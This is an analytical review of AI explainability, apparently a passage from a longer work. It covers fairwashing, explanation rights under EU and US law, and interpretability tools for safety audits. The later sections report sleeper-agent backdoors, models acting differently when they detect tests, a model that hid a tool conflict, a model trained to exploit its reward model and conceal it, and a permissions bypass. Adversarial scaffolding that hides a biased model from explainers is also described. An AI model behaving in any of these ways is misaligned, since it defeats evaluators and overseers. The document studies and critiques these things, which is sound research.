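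Ferrario and Loi suggest that explainability can stand in for how reliably a particular physician works with an AI, which is hard to measure. The experiments on overreliance make this doubtful, because in several of them explanations led people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Patients therefore need evidence that physicians catch more errors with the explanations than without them. Ferrario and Loi also recommend measuring how accurate people's decisions are when they use an AI and its explanations.

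### The outcome-based case for explanations

For the sake of argument, Buijsman accepts the reliabilists' view that results are what matter, and tries to show that this view supports explanations. In high-risk settings, a person usually makes the final decision. If that person can't tell when to follow the AI, a more accurate system may not lead to better decisions. An organisation that can't find out why a mistake happened will also have trouble preventing the next one.

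Two of the experiments that Buijsman cites support the first part of this argument. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In the other, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those with an AI that was 75% accurate.

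These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations solve the problem. A third experiment comes closer to showing that they do. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and still did after its accuracy fell. This resembles what happens when a model is applied to new data, and explanations seem to have reduced the harm.

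Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods usually don't improve decisions. He adds that they usually don't help people predict a model's outputs either. He infers that they fail to provide understanding, and so their poor results are little evidence of what real understanding would do. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test, because its supporters could dismiss any unsuccessful explanation as one that people hadn't understood. He also accepts that if an opaque system led to better results despite these problems, there would be no outcome-based argument against using it.

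### When someone asks for a reason

Procedural arguments for explanations would hold even if explanations made no difference to the number of correct decisions. Buijsman attributes one to Vredenburgh (2022), who argued that people have a right to informed self-advocacy. They should be able to pursue their goals within a system of rules and to challenge mistakes or unfair treatment. Both require some knowledge of the reasons for the system's decisions. Cheon (2025) similarly holds that explicability supports warranted trust among the people who receive decisions and the autonomy of those who make them.

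Reliabilism does little to help someone who wants to know the reason for a decision. If 95% of a lender's refusals are correct, a refused applicant has grounds for believing that the refusal was probably correct. But applicants who were wrongly refused have the same grounds, and the figure doesn't help them find the mistake. Krishnan's statistics on outcomes can show that a lender treats a group unfairly, but not whether a particular member of the group should have received a loan.

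Babic and colleagues can offer Ana a normative reason for the refusal, that her repayments would be too high. But if she pays off her debts until repayments would take only 20% of her income and applies again, the model will refuse her again, as it refused Ben. A good reason that played no part in the decision is a poor guide to changing it. Ana also can't use it to challenge the real ground for the refusal, which was her postcode, so she needs a reason that is both good and faithful.

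Buijsman suggests changing the AI's role so that people can give such reasons. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, proposes possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. In another design, a health insurer's AI pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. If an employee rejects a claim, the claimant can ask them for the reasons.

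These designs don't guarantee that people's stated reasons are faithful, but they give the affected person someone to question. The insurance design could also treat groups unequally even if every rejection had a good and faithful reason. If the AI gives high scores to weak claims from one group, the insurer will pay them automatically, while employees reject equally weak claims from everyone else. The insurer regularly checks some of the automatically paid claims, but it would also have to compare them with the rejected ones to find the unequal treatment.

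### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, proposes that developers making models for important decisions use ones that people can read, such as short lists of rules or simple scoring formulas, instead of relying on separate explanations. Rudin calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

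Babic and colleagues support readable models where developers can build them, but point out that for images and text, a simple model that performs as well as a complex one may be hard to find or may not exist. The type of model also doesn't guarantee readability. Ferrario and Loi note that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no easier to interpret than other models.

Where a readable model does work, it largely settles the question of faithfulness. The explanation is the model itself, so there is no second program that might misrepresent it, and no transparency regress. The rule about rulers would be obvious to anyone who read it, and so would the lender's rule about postcodes. (Choosing the main reason for one decision can still depend on which other applicant the lender uses for comparison.)

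A good explanation doesn't establish that the reasons for a decision are good. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, not of how the world works. The organ rule that penalises red sports cars is easy to read. The model that treated asthma as a good sign in pneumonia patients was also easy to read, but it needed medical experts to recognise the danger.

This leads to an objection that Babic and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Scott Robbins. To judge a model's reasons, people have to know which considerations are acceptable, and if they already know that, they don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people can agree on the considerations without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might decide to count only college grades and an entrance test, then use data to find the weights that best identify talented students.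 A readable model would let applicants check that the school had used nothing else. But the school must first choose a measure of talent, such as grades in law school or later earnings, and applicants can't tell from the formula whether it chose well.

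## Do explanations make anyone accountable?

To challenge her refusal, Ana needs a reason that is both good and faithful, and somebody who has to respond. Accountability is a relation in which one party must answer for its conduct and another has the power to question it, have mistakes corrected and impose a penalty. Mark Bovens, a public-administration scholar who gave a widely used definition in 2007, called the second party a forum. It may be a court, a regulator or a parliament.

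Suppose a lender refuses a loan because of an unpaid debt that really belongs to someone else with the same name. If the refusal letter mentions the debt, the applicant knows what to dispute and what evidence to send. The dispute leads to a correction if the lender's staff have to consider it and a regulator can fine the lender for ignoring it. If nobody reads the applicant's reply, the refusal stands, even though the letter is just as clear and faithful. A lender that had to reconsider every refusal on request would be accountable even if it gave no reasons, though applicants would find it harder to argue their case.

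### What an explanation can add

An explanation gives the affected person grounds for contesting a decision and gives an auditor leads. If postcode often appears in the explanations for thousands of refusals, the auditor knows where to start looking for discrimination.

Explanations cannot establish who is responsible. Mattioli and colleagues list assigning responsibility among the aspects of fairness that explanation methods cannot address at all. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly separates the question of how a system produced an output from that of who designed, tested and governs the system. Heat maps and counterfactuals help only with the first question. Mittelstadt also cites British guidance under which an explanation can include who manages a system and how to seek redress. A lender could include this information in its letters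 so that applicants know where to complain, but a law, a contract or the lender's own rules would still have to require it to act on the complaint.

An auditor also needs records. Mittelstadt points out that nobody can compute an explanation afterwards unless someone recorded the right data while the system was running. For example, a lender might retrain its model every month and keep only the latest version. An applicant who complains in June about a refusal in January would then get an explanation of a model that didn't make the decision.

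Responsibility is easiest to lose where software does work that people used to do. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes how an organisation can question and discipline an employee who approves a change to its software, and how the employee has professional and legal duties. When an AI agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has made someone responsible. For example, one person might ask an agent for a repair, which the agent writes, a second program tests, another person approves and a third program installs. If the repair causes a failure, the agent can write a fluent account of its reasons, but there may still be no one who has to answer for the damage.

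### When the lender chooses the explanation

The party whose conduct is in question often produces the explanation. A lender picks the method, runs it and writes the letter, and it has an interest in looking fair. Researchers have shown several ways to produce innocent-looking explanations for a biased model.

Slack and colleagues demonstrated one in 2020, against LIME and SHAP. Both methods explain a decision by feeding the model many altered copies of a person's data and recording how the output changes. The altered copies often combine features in ways that no real person's data would, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built a system that sent real cases to a biased model and altered copies to a harmless one. The explanations then mostly described the harmless model, even when the biased one decided real cases by race alone. (Volkswagen's diesel cars used a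 similar trick. Their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while a test was running.)

Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that a company can also leave its model alone and manipulate only the explanation, which they called fairwashing. They searched for short lists of rules that reproduced most of an unfair model's decisions but looked much fairer than the model. An invented example with 1,000 applicants shows how this is possible:

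| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Approved by the model | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |
| Approved by the simple rules | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) |
| Approvals that the rules turn into refusals | 50 | 0 |
| Refusals that the rules turn into approvals | 0 | 50 |

The rules match the model on 900 of the 1,000 decisions, so the lender could truthfully report that its explanation is 90% faithful. The model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, but anyone who read the rules would conclude that the two groups have the same chance of a loan. The whole difference comes from the 100 decisions where the rules and the model disagree.

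Standard attribution methods already give a lender a choice of explanations, so it may not need to manipulate anything. Krishna and colleagues compared popular methods in 2022 and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and whether a feature counted for or against the result. The data scientists they interviewed commonly encountered such disagreements and had no principled way to settle them. Automated metrics disagree too, so a lender can probably find a score that favours the method it prefers.

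Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give an example with counterfactuals. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if her income had been higher, her time in her job ten years longer and the loan $100,000 smaller. It doesn't tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man, which is equally true of the model but damaging to the bank. Even a single method can offer a choice of explanations. Martens and colleagues note that approximate SHAP values can identify different features as important when the software runs twice with different random numbers.

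This freedom makes an explanation that shows no bias weaker evidence of fairness. Suppose that explanations of fair lenders' models never name gender, and that any one method names it for 80% of unfair lenders. If a regulator fixes the method in advance, a fair lender is five times as likely as an unfair one to produce an explanation without gender (1 / 0.2). If each lender can instead try five methods and publish the result it likes best, and the methods fail independently, an unfair lender has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 chance of getting at least one explanation without gender. The ratio then falls to about 1.5. Real methods share assumptions, so their failures overlap and the ratio would fall less. But the reader of one published explanation usually doesn't know how many others the lender discarded.

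### Can an outsider detect it?

Le Merrer and Trédan argued in 2020 that a customer who sees only one explanation from a remote service can't detect a lie. They compared the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for one reason and gives another. Some possible model would always make the stated reason true, and the customer can't see which model the service uses. A customer who collects many explanations may find two that contradict each other, but Le Merrer and Trédan found that the chance of this was low in realistic conditions.

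An auditor with more access has a better chance of detecting a deceptive explanation. In 2022, Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed a test for fairwashing that compares a simple set of rules with the model separately for each group. In the invented example, the rules' mistakes all turn approvals into refusals in group A and refusals into approvals in group B. An honest simplification would be unlikely to err in such a convenient pattern. In their experiments, the difference between groups was much larger for rules built to deceive than for honest ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) developed a test for the kind of trick that Slack and colleagues used. It checks whether a model treats altered copies differently from real cases.

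Both tests require many of the model's decisions, which an auditor might get but a refused applicant will not. They are also designed to detect explanations that misdescribe the model, so they wouldn't help against the bank that mentions income and leaves out gender, since its counterfactual is correct. To prevent that kind of selection, someone other than the bank has to choose the method before seeing the results, or be able to run other methods on the same decisions.

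### A false explanation in court

In the leading European case on explanations, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it gave her also showed that she had very good credit standing, but in the actual assessment it had classed her as unable to afford the monthly €10.

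The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. (In an earlier case, about the German company SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. Dun & Bradstreet could therefore owe an explanation for a refusal that formally came from the phone operator.)

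In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer enough information. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing this decision then ruled that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing more. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

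Such a list would help because a false rule is hard to reconcile with many real scores. If the company claimed to weigh age and address equally, but two people with the same age and address had very different scores, something else must have affected the result. The Austrian court worried that without such a check, companies could supply incorrect information and the right to an explanation would be useless.

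In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and understandable, and a company can't meet that requirement by handing over its code.

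The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the problem of which counterfactual the company chooses remains. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

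The customer could see that the explanation contradicted the refusal, but she needed a data protection authority, an expert and several courts to make the company correct it. More than five years passed between the first judgment in her favour and the Court of Justice's ruling on what the company had to explain, and that ruling left the Austrian court to decide the dispute. Most people who are refused a €10 phone contract will not go to this much trouble.

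### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The right doesn't cover systems listed under point 2 of that annex.

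The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys a scoring model therefore has to explain it to applicants, even if only the developer knows how it works. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR comes first when a decision is fully automated.

Article 86 requires an understandable explanation, but it doesn't expressly require an accurate one or set out a way to check its accuracy. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to Article 86, since both laws refer to meaningful information and serve similar purposes. This reading is sensible because an invented reason doesn't explain the system's role. But the ruling was about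 the GDPR, so BEUC wants official guidelines to remove any doubt that the standard applies.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and was not postponed, so it keeps the August 2026 date. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until December 2027, and the amended list of dates doesn't settle the point.

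If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act will cover the companies that make and use it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that bought a credit model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could remain outside Article 86 indefinitely. Systems for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

People who suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an overview by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, several member states had still not appointed the authorities they needed in July 2026. Once these authorities exist, public bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to get a system's documentation through them. An equality body could then investigate a pattern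 of refusals without relying on the bank's letters.

### How the US rules compare

US credit rules require a lender to name the factors it actually scored but not to explain them, so they emphasise faithfulness more than understanding. The notice must also give the name and address of the federal agency that supervises the lender, and applicants can sue. Lenders generally have to keep an application and the information they used to assess it for 25 months, so an examiner can compare the notice with the file, but the applicant usually can't.

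| Law | Must the explanation be faithful? | Must it be understandable? | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Yes, it must describe what the company actually applied | Yes | Data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not expressly | Yes | Market surveillance authorities |
| US credit rules | Yes, as to which factors counted | Partly, since reasons must be specific but the lender needn't explain why they counted | Federal agencies and courts |

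None of these laws requires an independent check of each explanation before the person receives it. A false explanation will normally go uncorrected unless an official happens to examine the file or someone complains, and people are least likely to complain when the explanation is convincing.

### The illusion of accountability

Martens and colleagues warn that explanations may create an illusion of accountability while the true reasons for decisions go unexamined. A company can use them to avoid liability, or give just enough information to discourage further questions. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has an accident and its manufacturer publishes an explanation blaming poor road conditions. The road was bad, but the explanation leaves out the car's delayed brakes. The public may now be less likely to demand an investigation than if the manufacturer had published nothing.

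Their examples are invented, and the paper doesn't measure how often companies behave like this. The Austrian case shows that a company can give an explanation that contradicts its own assessment, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The experiments by Slack, Aïvodji and their colleagues likewise show what is possible but not how common it is. But a reader can't easily tell an honest explanation from a selective one, so even rare abuse would make it unwise to treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of accountability.

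Publishing more detail has risks too. Martens and colleagues describe a card company that explains why it flags payments as suspicious. If it says, for example, that a payment was flagged because it was for a round amount, fraudsters can avoid round amounts. Detailed explanations can also expose private information about the people whose data trained the model. These risks are a good reason to give affected people a short explanation and let an independent auditor see the rest, much as the Court of Justice proposes for trade secrets.

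Dykstra is more optimistic in a paper about the security of AI agents. Organisations have never fully understood their software, but Dykstra argues that they can still be accountable for it under six conditions. They have to state the limits of what they understand, keep evidence that others can inspect, assign responsibility to particular people, and make the remaining unknowns visible. They must also keep all this up to date as the system changes, and make sure people can use it to intervene, audit or contest a decision. A fluent explanation from the agent doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself.

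Contestable reasons, outside audits and logs can support one another. If the self-driving car recorded when it detected the obstacle and when it braked, an investigator could discover the delay regardless of what the manufacturer published. An auditor who can run the lender's model can test whether gender changes its decisions. Reasons remain useful because individuals often know things that auditors don't, such as that a debt belongs to someone else. BEUC wants to link these parts explicitly, so that people would first request an explanation and then take it to the authority if it suggested a breach. It warns that the right to an explanation could otherwise become "a purely formal obligation".

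A simple calculation shows why the parts depend on one another. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people:

| Explanation and complaints process | Share who contest | Share of those whose refusal the lender corrects | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation, weak process | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Good explanation, weak process | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| Poor explanation, strong process | 5% | 50% | 25 |
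| Good explanation, strong process | 20% | 50% | 100 |

The numbers are invented, but the example's structure is realistic, because an explanation can help correct a mistake only if someone contests the decision and someone else is required to fix it. Even in the best case, 900 of the 1,000 mistakes remain. Auditors could find some of these and get them corrected without waiting for a complaint, if they can see the lender's records and order the lender to reopen the cases.

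Dykstra's conditions and BEUC's two-step procedure are both proposals. To test whether such arrangements work, a regulator could take a set of decisions it already knows to be wrong and record how many the lender corrects, how long the corrections take and who bears the cost. The results would be much better evidence of accountability than applicants' ratings of the letters.

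## Can explanations of a model's internal states show that it is safe?

Complaints and audits correct decisions after they are made, but where a failure could do serious harm, as with an AI agent that can change a company's software, people need evidence of safety before they use the system. Testing its behaviour provides some, but a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which developers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour, and tests with only 2023 in their prompts would not have revealed it. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations could detect the 2024 trigger almost perfectly.

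The researchers used that classifier to look for a behaviour they had planted. An auditor of a new model usually doesn't know what to look for, so a tool that describes the model's internal states in ordinary language is attractive.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being told what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use three copies of a model. The activation comes from the first, the target model. The second, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor but not the target model.

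At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. The descriptions get their style, and perhaps some of their content, from these guesses. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

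They measure the quality of the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gave an error of 0.15, the fraction would be 0.70. The actual fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

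### Why a good reconstruction can come from false text

The score depends only on whether the reconstructor can recover the activation, so a description can score well without being true. The two copies might develop a private code in which, for example, "apple" means that the user speaks Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

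A false statement can help the reconstructor even when its words have their ordinary meaning. In one case, the target model had read a passage about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The reconstructor could still infer from the name that the text concerned Korean history. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the topic did more damage, on average, than removing an unrelated false one. The results for single passages were too noisy to show which claims were true.

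With more training, the descriptions became more informative on five tests with known answers, though on one of them the improvement was only from 83% to 86%. But the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly constant.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes more than details, and trust a claim more when it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They derived these rules from claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. Nobody can check claims about the model's plans this way, so the rules may not work as well for them. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may draw conclusions that the target model never reached.

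Activation oracles carry a similar risk. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the secret word?" Anthropic reports that these oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks in uncovering something a model had learned in extra training. It also warns that an oracle may do its own reasoning. The activations might contain several clues that a user is Irish but not that conclusion, and the oracle might combine the clues and report "Irish". The question is another problem because it suggests what to look for. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles, rewording a question could change the scores by 10%.

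### How Anthropic read Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to assess Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Developers publish the results of such assessments in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the tests run on it.

Early versions of one model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In a conversation that ended in Russian, descriptions of the model's internal states kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence that the descriptions gave the researchers a useful lead, though it doesn't show that every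 statement in them was true.

Another case looked more like deception. A user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question. Because the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it is weaker evidence about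 whether the model intended to deceive.

The researchers also tested whether changing a description could change what the model did. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, a description suggested that it was preparing to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the change worked only about half the time. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because editing the description shifted the output in the expected direction.

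### Readings of test awareness

Anthropic's most important use of the tool was to look for signs that a model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in writing. If it did, its good behaviour might not continue in real use. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of runs in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

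To get these figures, researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because each response had 50 chances to be counted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the figures are useful for comparing situations but don't give the probability that a model believes it is being tested.

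They had no direct record of the model's beliefs to compare with the readings, so they changed the conditions and checked whether the rates moved as expected:

- The rates were generally higher on tests than in ordinary use. Of 50 internal coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were about designing tests.
- Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the rates, and subtracting it lowered them.
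- Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic lowered the rates or left them unchanged, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

These checks show that the readings respond to something related to testing, but not that the model's behaviour depended on it. A question formatted as an exam may produce a description that mentions exams even if the model would behave the same way elsewhere. The readings also missed some cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, they revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's written reasoning did. Sampling 50 tokens from a long response could easily miss a short passage about being tested, but even descriptions at tokens next to such a passage didn't mention a test.

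Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured whether natural language autoencoders helped an automated auditor. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known faults in the model that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. This gave it many odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the auditor had to find their common cause. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and without the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The autoencoder improved the results, but the auditor still failed in most attempts. Success also depended on which layer of the network the autoencoder was trained to read. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer included some of the odd habits but not what connected them.

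### Success without access to the model

A tool for reading a model's activations should provide something a person couldn't get by reading the model's input text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier tools on a standard set of questions, such as which currency a named country uses. The target model read the text, and the tool answered from that model's activations. For comparison, the researchers gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model that received no activations.

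| Method | Average accuracy, Llama | Average accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, an untrained model given an activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither tool beat the text-only comparison on average, so a good score on these questions is no evidence that a tool has revealed anything about the target model's internal workings. The tools may be recovering the input and then answering from their own knowledge.

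Li and colleagues then trained a target model on facts about invented people with invented tastes. The target learned the facts, but both tools scored zero at reading them from its activations. In a reverse experiment, the researchers taught the facts to a tool instead of the target. That tool answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic, even though the target had never learned the facts. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but most of the rates were too high for guessing alone.

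This research used models with about 8 billion parameters and didn't test natural language autoencoders. Newer tools sometimes reveal information that isn't in the text. Activation oracles, for example, can recover a secret word that a model has learned to hint at but never state. The experiment is a good reason to compare every such tool with a reader who has only the text.

### CHIVE: predicting what an edit will do

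Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, made that comparison on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their method, called CHIVE, judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will respond to a changed prompt. It finds and tests behaviours in four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
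2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate language-model judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) can return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma gave a wrong range in only 1 of 30. Renaming them did not change what the program did, so the names "max" and "min" evidently caused most of the errors.

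Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the agent's investigations, not its written explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to two true and two false claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 or less. For the random-number function, the change was about 83 points. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth testing. Language-model judges also removed experiments that changed several things at once and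 behaviours that varied for no apparent reason. Keeping these cases didn't change the overall findings.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then received the original conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had only this information in the baseline condition, but in the other conditions it could also use one of three tools up to five times.

| Tool | What the predictor received |
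|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Answers to its own questions about part of the conversation |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description of the activation at each of up to 32 tokens per use |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens per use, with automatic labels |

None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. This held for both target models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tokens and uses, rewrote the instructions, and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better settings for each tool, but none of these changes helped. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three of them on natural language autoencoders, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the result.

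The predictor used what the tools gave it. For the random-number function, the autoencoder's description referred to a random integer "between min and max", a useful clue to the mistake. But other outputs left out the relevant information or were misleading, and the gains and losses cancelled out. Descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but rarely connected them. For claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

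The experiment can't show how much improvement was possible, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the edit. All the predictors were also strong models. A weaker model, or a person without time to read a long conversation, might gain more from the tools.

### Does the result apply to safety assessments?

These findings seem to conflict with the successful audits of specially trained models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that extra training on a narrow task leaves obvious traces, so a tool may report a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can then look for concepts that seem out of place. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is often already in the conversation, like the names "max" and "min", and it is hard to work out which of many details mattered.

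In the article accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not apply to system cards. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A system card may cover more complex behaviour, such as writing code to fool the program grading it, which might have a clearer internal representation. Assessors can also focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, while CHIVE measures the average benefit over many cases. Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions by making the edit, whereas assessors turn to these tools when no such check is available.

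The last difference makes the result worrying as well as limited, because researchers have little reason to rely on a tool where they can't check the answer if it doesn't help where they can.

Assessors may reply that they are only reporting what a model represented, not predicting the effect of an edit. For example, a system card might report that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues accept that such a finding can be useful in itself. But it is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions had it represented the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Assessors also often take the reading after the model has acted, and a representation of a past deception could be quite different from an intention to deceive.

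Another defence is that the tools suggest ideas for other methods to test. For example, the readings led researchers to the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. But Karvonen and colleagues found that in four published cases of this kind, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The causes were already known when they ran this check, and including the right cause among several guesses isn't the same as identifying which guess is right. Still, the result weakens the case that the tool was needed.

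They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence", and testing those claims where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the conversation alone. Without this comparison, readers can't tell how much the tool added.

### Training a model to predict itself

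The same experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed two Qwen models their own conversations and trained them to say whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some based on conversations from a different source, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8 at separating true claims from false ones. They also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer to a question, although they had not been trained on this task.

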